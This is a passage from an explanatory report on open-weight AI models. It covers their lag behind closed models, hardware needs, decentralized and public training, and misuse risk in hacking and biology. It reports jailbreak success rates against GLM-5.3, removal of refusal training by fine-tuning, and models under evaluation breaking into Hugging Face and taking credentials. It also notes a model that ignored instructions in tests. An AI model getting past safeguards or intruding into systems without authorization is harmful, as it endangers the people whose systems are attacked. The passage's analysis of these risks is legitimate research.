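Meta's choices have mattered even more. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models protect privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve with outsiders' help. Meta later reportedly considered abandoning its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI. If Meta had published the weights, the best open model that month would have trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by less than 3 points instead of almost 8.

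In June, Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* cited Meta as one sign that good open models might stop appearing. Within a few months, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little when others run its models, and the licence's revenue limit lets it charge the largest hosts.

Chinese labs began to publish their models mostly because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, according to Interconnects. Few customers there would have tried an unknown closed model from China. Moonshot found American users this way. Fortune reports that Cursor used Moonshot's model, Kimi, to help build its coding agent and that DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work.

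Once a lab is well known, it has less to gain from giving its models away. Alibaba has long kept its largest Qwen models closed so that it can sell them through its cloud business, and Alderson notes that it increasingly released other models there first. But DeepSeek's success with R1 pushed some companies towards open models, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones. In July 2026, days after K3 came out, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot compromised by selling K3 for 11 days and K3.1 Pro for 12 before publishing their weights, so no other host could undercut it during that time.

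China's government could overrule all of these companies, but for now it favours openness. Xi Jinping committed the country's AI industry to open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and the Beijing Municipal Government promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Interconnects infers that Chinese officials don't think current models are dangerous enough to restrict. They might change their minds if a model could help attack Chinese systems, or if they decided that open weights mainly helped American companies. China set a precedent in 2020 when it added content-recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. If it did the same for weights, the best open models would come from companies that are currently about three months further behind the frontier.

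Those companies have their own reasons to publish their models. Mistral charges for its better models and gives away small ones to advertise the company. Epoch lists Magistral Small as having unrestricted weights, Mistral Large 2 as having weights for non-commercial use only, and Mistral Medium 3 as available only through an API. Nvidia's free Nemotron models help it sell chips.

Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, probably for a similar reason, to attract customers to the computing it rents out. Ergo also gives customers who are wary of Chinese models an American alternative. Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot, so Ergo's lag is further evidence that having many chips isn't enough to produce a leading model.

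### What would settle the question

The best test is whether the lag grows as compute budgets diverge. If the frontier labs' compute continued to quadruple each year while that of the leading open developers tripled, a tenfold difference would become about 13-fold after one year and 24-fold after three. If distillation and the other shortcuts also stayed as useful as they are now, the formula above implies that the lag would grow by about 1.4 months a year.

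That would be hard to see at first. The choice between Epoch's generous and strict rules changes the measured lag by two months, and a single release like K3.1 Pro can cut it by more than that. The rise from three months to four between Epoch's two studies is what one would expect if compute were pulling the frontier labs ahead, but it's too small to prove it. Researchers would need to apply one rule for several years, preferably to private tests, and get better estimates of the compute that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu actually use, including rented and smuggled chips. If the lag were still four to six months after the difference in compute had doubled, that would be strong evidence that efficiency and copying can make up for fewer chips. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that a company had decided not to publish a good model.

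## What can be done with open weights on local and shared hardware?

Supporters and critics of open weights also disagree about how much anyone outside the large companies can do with a downloaded model. Supporters point to capable models that run on laptops and to groups that train new ones over the internet. Critics answer that the best open models need dozens of data-centre chips to run, and that no model trained over the internet comes near the frontier. Both sides have their facts right. How much someone can do depends on which model they need and whether they want to run it or train a new one.

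### How much memory a model needs

A chip generates text quickly only if the weights are in its own fast memory. At 4 bits each, a weight takes up half a byte, so Kimi K3's 2,800 billion weights need

2,800 × 0.5 = 1,400 GB

The published weights of Moonshot AI's K3 take up about 1,560 GB, so holding them takes 20 H100s, which have 80 GB each. Moonshot stored the attention layers and some other parts more precisely than the rest, which adds a little to the size. It recommends running K3 on 64 or more closely linked chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 GB each, can just about run K3 on its own, but few organisations have one.

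A model with 40 billion weights needs only about 20 GB. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB that cost under $2,500 in August 2025. The card also has to hold a cache of intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, which the model would otherwise have to compute again. Epoch AI allows slightly more than half a byte per weight, a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and some overhead for the software:

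20.1 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (overhead) = 28.7 GiB

The card's 32 GB equal 29.8 of these slightly larger units, so 40 billion weights is about the limit.

Longer conversations lower that limit. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. Epoch estimates that this increases the cache to 15 GiB and leaves room for only about 25 billion weights. An average agent request on OpenRouter has 86,200 tokens, which at the same rate would need a cache of about 70 GiB, more than twice the card's memory. Some newer designs need a much smaller cache. K3, for instance, uses a form of attention that takes less memory in 69 of its 93 layers.

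### Speed and the number of users

To write one token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses for that token. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used per token

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives speeds for open models on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. To run a model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits, the laptop must read about 40 GB from memory for each token. Its M4 Max chip can read 546 GB per second, which limits it to about 14 tokens per second, and in practice it writes 8 to 12. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, so the same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. Models built this way suit machines that have plenty of memory but can't read it very fast. Speed still falls by 30–50% once a conversation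 passes about 10,000 tokens.

A chip that serves several people at once can read each weight once and apply it to all of their next tokens. But each user needs a separate cache in memory. On the RTX 5090, a model with 27 billion weights leaves about 14 GiB free, enough for two conversations of 8,000 tokens. A data-centre server has room for far more conversations, so it can produce each token more cheaply than a card that serves one person.

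### How good a model fits on one machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson compared the best models that fit on a top gaming GPU with the best models overall. They drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
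| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index included the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LMArena result fits that warning because developers can't see users' questions in advance, though they can still tune a model to please voters. However, the small models were gaining 125 points a year on LMArena while frontier models were gaining 80.

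According to Mozilla, by September 2026 the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Mozilla presumably meant a smaller server than one that can hold K3. The best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader, so most of the gap came from using a smaller machine. Because Mozilla measures the gap in points and Epoch measures it in months, it is hard to tell whether the lag Epoch found has grown or shrunk since 2025.

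The trend is clearer when the machine stays the same. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run at five or more tokens per second. The best model's score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, on an earlier version of the index than Mozilla's. Apple did not raise the memory limit in that time, so the gain came almost entirely from better models and compression. A score of 40 does not represent twice the ability of a score of 20, so it means little to say, as the article does, that local AI improves twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

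The article's result for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B matters more for people with ordinary budgets. The model scored 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many weights. At 4 bits, Qwen takes 15 GB, so it fits on a gaming card. However, both scores come from full-precision versions running in data centres. The article estimates that compressing a model like Qwen to 4 bits lowers its score by one to three points, and that V4 Flash loses somewhat more because it needs heavier compression to fit on the laptop.

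### Running a model oneself or renting a host

Saving money is rarely a good reason to buy a graphics card for one person. In 2025, the $2,500 price of an RTX 5090 would have bought almost 14 billion tokens from hosts of Qwen 235B, a model far too large for the card. At 50 tokens per second, the card would need almost nine years of continuous use to generate that many. This comparison slightly understates the card's value, because most of the tokens that customers pay for are input, which a card can process much faster, but it also leaves out the cost of the card's electricity.

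An organisation would need to use K3 heavily to justify the cost of running it itself. Patel's base cost of compute implies roughly $11,000 to $17,000 a year per H100, so 64 of them would cost $0.7 million to $1.1 million. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the same money would buy 47 to 73 billion. If 1,000 employees each generated 20,000 tokens on 250 days a year, they would use 5 billion. Input tokens also cost up to $3 per million, so an organisation that runs many agents would break even sooner, but most others would pay less by using a host.

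Privacy is a better reason to own the hardware, because a company that hosts an open model still has to process its customers' text in readable form. But Mozilla notes that closed services come with security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and an option not to store data. A hospital that runs a model on its own server has to arrange the equivalents itself.

As a middle option, a customer can rent chips by the hour and run their own copy of the model on them. The customer then controls which version runs, but still depends on a cloud company.

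### Why open models reach production less often

Mozilla's survey found that developers who use open models are less likely to have one in a finished product than developers who use closed models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which describes the same survey of 1,494 developers, breaks this down by company size. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share with one in a finished product rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. Among those who use open models, it rises only from 53% to 57%.

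SlashData argues that the obstacle to using open models is the tools around them, such as those for hosting, upgrading and managing versions. A closed service handles these tasks for its customers. If money or expertise were the obstacle, SlashData reasons, large companies would do much better with open models than small ones do. Mozilla adds that developers who had given up on open models complained more about the difficulty of operating them than those who stayed, but no more about cost or compliance. Among all users of open models, 23% named complex deployment as a challenge and 22% named a lack of specialised support.

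That is reasonable evidence that deployment is a bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Half of the developers use both kinds of model, and some may try ideas on a free open model, then choose a closed one for the product because it is better. Large companies may also demand more from a supplier than small ones do, which would hide any benefit of their bigger budgets. Infrastructure cost was still the most common complaint overall. If SlashData is right, better tools or a good hosting company would close much of the gap, though a hosting company would bring back some of the dependence that open weights are supposed to end.

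### How to train one model on distant machines

People who run an existing model still depend on its developer for the next one, so some groups want to build new models by pooling hardware over the internet.

In the simplest method, data parallelism, every machine has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each batch, the machines exchange their changes to the weights and average them, so that all the copies stay the same. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that one exchange over home connections would take eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The training run needs about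 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

One method, DiLoCo, reduces communication by having each machine train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of machines, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need roughly six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

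Another solution is to send less. For Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, the company Covenant AI had each participant send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for every change, which makes the message smaller by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The participants kept the changes they had not sent and added them to the next round, so little was lost. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, bringing the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chips worked for 20 minutes at a time and then waited 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy 94.5% of the time.

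Both of these methods require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most gaming cards. The startup Pluralis Research instead divides the model's layers among machines, and each machine does its part of the calculation and passes on the result, compressed about a hundredfold. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors, most of them with consumer cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights this way in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network got 63% as much training out of each unit of compute as a cluster of H100s would have.

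Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines, because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and each machine can do this separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, another startup, trained INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 machines, starting from one of Alibaba's models.

### What groups have trained over the internet

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for a training run at six calculations per weight per token. It gives these figures for four internet runs:

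| Model | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 16,000 times as many |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,300 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,000 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 36,000 times as many |

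Covenant-72B was the largest such run as of March 2026. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the checkpoint of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get. Training over the internet can therefore produce a respectable model for its compute. But Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and the chat version of Covenant-72B scored only 26% on the MATH test, where DeepSeek reported 84% for its smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion weights. The two companies may have used different versions of the test, but that would not explain such a wide gap.

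The participants in the Covenant run were not hobbyists either, since each had to supply at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips newer than the H100. About 17 participants contributed at any one time. The run shows that owners of small clusters can combine them without anyone's permission. Pluralis used ordinary people's graphics cards, but it kept a central program to control which machines may join. It also designed the system so that no participant holds all the weights, and it wants to make extracting them impossible. That could help contributors earn money from a model they trained together, but it would remove the main attraction of open weights, which is that anyone can download the model and run it alone.

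In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. However, Covenant-72B used 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, which is well below that pace.

Epoch thinks the techniques for training over the internet could work at frontier scale and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, one forty-fifth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, contains about $30 billion of equipment, and that much money would buy enough AI chips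 for a frontier run. To reach the frontier, a training network would therefore probably have to pay its participants too, and it would need a source of income to do so. Epoch does not expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Large companies benefit from the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that they have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that this lets a company build several smaller sites where electricity is available instead of one very large one. Prime Intellect trained its own later model in a conventional cluster. *INTELLECT-3* announces that model, which has more than 100 billion weights, and publishes the data and code along with it. Renting a cluster evidently still has advantages for a small company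 that wants a good model soon.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun's Project Tapestry is meant to pool data as well as chips. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the first results, from 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any of their data. When a site lost its connection, the others continued with the last update they had received.

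With the same total amount of training, halving the number of exchanges made the result about a third worse. DiLoCo lost much less from infrequent exchanges, perhaps because its machines trained on similar text, while Tapestry's partners are supposed to contribute different data. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. A coalition of rich and poor countries would face the same imbalance on a larger scale.

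The project also tested whether training a model on culturally specific text would make it reflect that culture, since this is much of the reason to want a national version. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. AI Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. If it can find the compute, data and money, it would attempt a frontier-scale run in summer 2027 at the earliest.

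### Public compute

Governments can avoid the communication problem by buying a cluster and sharing it. So far these clusters have been small next to the labs'.

In 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Spending the whole budget on compute at Patel's base cost would pay for about 25,000 to 39,000 H100s, around 2% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A much smaller pilot began in January 2024, using mainly time on existing federal supercomputers and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers apply for a share, so the pilot is useful for many modest projects, but it was never meant for training a frontier model.

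The European Union has gone further with its "AI factories", which give startups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. OpenAI had more than 70 times as many H100-equivalents. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and wanted to raise €20 billion for them. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, all newer and faster than H100s, but by the time they were running, the labs would have more compute too.

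Switzerland has done the most with a public supercomputer. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer. The wider research programme behind Apertus receives more than 20 million Swiss francs for 2025–2028, not counting the cost of Alps. The developers published the weights, data and training code, as Mozilla notes, so Apertus meets a standard of openness that the well-known open models don't.

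Training the largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, assuming six per weight per token. That is 13 times as many as Covenant-72B and slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 in January 2026. The Swiss team therefore had enough chips to train on the scale of a leading open model, but Apertus performed nowhere near as well as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, used later methods and probably ran many more experiments and did much more reinforcement learning. Apertus also left out data whose owners had objected to its use. A government that wants a competitive public model would have to pay for researchers and years of experiments as well as a large machine.

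The research commons that Konwinski proposed in mid-2026 is meant to bring these together. Researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build it, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. The proposal sets no budget or number of chips, so it's too early to compare it with the European or American programmes.

The Decentralization Research Center is more optimistic about what people can do without matching the frontier. Its *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), based on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, finds working options for everything except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. This finding fits the evidence on running models but is less reassuring about building them, because the best local models come from companies that own or rent large clusters.

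### Evidence that would settle it

For local use, someone would need to repeat Epoch's 2025 comparison with private tests, run on the compressed models that people use. The tests should include long agent tasks, since those use the most memory, which is limited on a small machine. If models on a gaming card were still within a year of the frontier on such work, most individuals and small organisations would have a real alternative to closed services. If the models were that close only on short questions, these users would still need a data centre for the work that customers now pay most for.

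The next large run will be a good test of training over the internet. At Epoch's growth rate, a successor to Covenant-72B should use about 10²⁵ calculations by March 2027. To pass the test, it would also have to match ordinary open models of the same date rather than ones from 2023. A public project could reach that scale sooner, since Apertus has already used almost that much compute. If a team with a few thousand public chips trained one of the best open models, it would show that countries can build good models without a frontier lab's budget. If well-funded teams kept falling years behind, people who run open models would still depend on a handful of companies for new ones.

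## Does withholding weights reduce the danger?

Someone who runs a capable model on their own hardware can use it without anyone watching, which is one reason some people want labs to keep the most capable models closed. Advocates of open models reply that people misuse closed models too, that defenders need strong models as much as attackers do, and that critics rarely show how much harm a release adds. For years both sides argued mostly from theory, but in the summer of 2026 Chinese developers published models that can find and exploit software flaws largely on their own, so the arguments can now be tested against some evidence.

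### Who loses access when a lab cuts people off

Mozilla's Krikorian argues that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers, because that power comes from its contracts, not from the model. He writes that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". He adds that most developers of leading open-weight models are outside Washington's reach anyway.

The claim about customers is wrong for some of the best-documented cases. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two that Anthropic reported: "vibe hacking", in which a criminal used Claude to help extort money from organisations, and a spying campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking. Both attackers used Anthropic's service, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Nobody could have cut them off if they had been running an open model on their own machines. But an attacker who loses an account can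 now switch to an open model, so closing the account only takes away what the closed model can do beyond the best open substitute.

Krikorian's point about foreign developers is stronger. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking.

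No American law could have made Zhipu wait longer than two weeks, but an agreement with China might have. The delay is at least a sign that a Chinese lab sees a reason to wait.

### Misuse of closed models

Advocates also say that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Rivals distil closed models, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that closed models it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July. Controls on customers don't protect against a model that the developer itself is running.

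These cases show that closed models can do harm, but not that they are as easy to misuse as open ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple ways of getting past safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison. Amazon's discovery also shows that more skilled attempts can succeed against Claude.

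Two government bodies also found the safeguards on open models weak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered testers, who easily overcame the few refusals they met. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, though the model was possibly harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models.

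Zhipu said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and users can remove it by fine-tuning.

In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits, a security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show that criminals are interested, which is much weaker evidence than a record of successful attacks.

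### How far open models trail at hacking

Withholding a model keeps its hacking abilities scarce only until open models catch up, and the measured lag is much shorter than years.

| Evaluator | Open model | Closed models of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
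| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch's figure does not by itself show that this trend has reversed, because the two organisations use different end dates. AISI counts the months from the closed model's release to the open model's, while Barry counts back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind, much the same as GLM-5.2.

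For the separate tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 problems, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. The hardest part of the evaluation was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and cost about $46 per run, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

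On Epoch's cybersecurity version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, while the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, possibly because Fable 5's safeguards pass such requests to an older model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

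### What a delay of months is worth to defenders

Anthropic's Mythos Preview offers the best evidence of what defenders can do with a head start. Some organisations got it in April, almost five months before an open model came close to matching it, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

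Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of them. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access to Mythos Preview was only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. Mozilla could have used those techniques with an older model, though presumably with less success.

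Firefox installs updates automatically for most of its users, so one company's access to Mythos Preview protected many people who had no access themselves. Other software is much harder to fix. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He offers this as a reason not to publish dangerous capabilities. But if a hospital needs two years to replace old equipment, withholding a model for six months won't give it enough time. A delay mainly helps organisations that can act before it ends, and the people who rely on their software.

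Zhipu's two-week window was probably too short for even the fastest defenders. If defenders need six months on average, Commey's formula gives a two-week window about a 7% chance of success, compared with 52% for a six-month window.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that if the labs learn to make their closed models trustworthy, those models will have a lead of about six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare for them. He is neutral on open weights and stresses that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

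### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most cited example of defenders needing an open model comes from Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. At the time, it didn't know whose model was behind the intrusion.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The company then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack material. So it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The data, including stolen credentials in the log, never left its systems.

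People drew much broader conclusions from this than Hugging Face had. David Sacks wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". But the company's disclosure says that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommends that, before an emergency, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves.

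That is a good reason not to ban existing open models, a step US officials were considering that same month. It's a weaker reason to publish the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job despite being about four months behind the closed frontier at hacking. Analysing a past attack also takes less capability than discovering new flaws before an attacker does, which is where a frontier model would help most.

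Closed labs could meet some of the need by relaxing their guardrails for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI had already made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A company under attack can use such a model only if it registered beforehand, and it would still have to send its data to the lab. Developers of open-source software and small security teams are the least likely to be on a lab's list of vetted users, and Zhipu argues that they should have advanced tools too.

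### Marginal risk, worked through on one case

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk of open models. Researchers had often disagreed because each had examined a different part of the problem.

Their method has six steps, and an Epoch AI experiment from autumn 2026 is a good test case for it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users.

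1. Specify the threat. An attacker with little skill or money wants to attack Firefox users during the days between the publication of a fix and its arrival on their computers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Experts could already do this, and so could closed models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. But few people had the expertise or access to such a model.
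3. Examine the existing defences. Firefox now ships updates every week, and it has built-in protections that can stop an attack even when a flaw exists.
4. Measure what the open model adds. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 in compute for each.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Developers can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and ship them sooner. But GLM-5.3 needed only 12 hours in its fastest attempt, so a weekly update may be too slow.
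6. State the uncertainties. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute. Epoch also spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including the test environment, so a beginner would probably need much more than $1,000 to get started.

In this case the added risk looks real. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave the use of AI to detect software vulnerabilities as an example of low marginal risk, but they said this assessment would change as models and defences improved.

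However, the fourth step lacks a comparison with what the same attacker could get from a closed model with its safeguards on. Anthropic found that its public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards off, so the danger from a closed model depends largely on how well its safeguards work. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Zhipu itself, and none of them refused. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like an attacker's. A closed GLM-5.3 with equally lax safeguards would therefore have been about as dangerous, but Zhipu could have fixed its safeguards afterwards. It can't change the copies of an open model that others already have.

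Even a complete analysis wouldn't settle whether to publish the weights. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the method gives the steps of an assessment but no exact criteria for judging the result. Someone still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable in return for the benefits.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce with a less burdensome measure. The article said the best models at the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but GLM-5.3 has since made that claim out of date for hacking. The rule is also harder to apply to open models than to most products, because a regulator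 who waits for evidence of harm can't then recall the model. The article partly accepts this, since it would allow governments to require independent tests and a documented decision before a release.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and older. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites both decisions. These decisions show that the companies were worried, but neither company had measured how much its model would help someone working in a real laboratory.

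*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without. On a typical single task, the AI users were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial therefore rules out a huge advantage from the models of that time, but a substantial one remains possible.

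The trial is a poor guide to current models. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scores about 155 on the ECI, higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released only as the trial was ending. Better models might help beginners much more, or a lack of practical skills might still hold beginners back. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that finding doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

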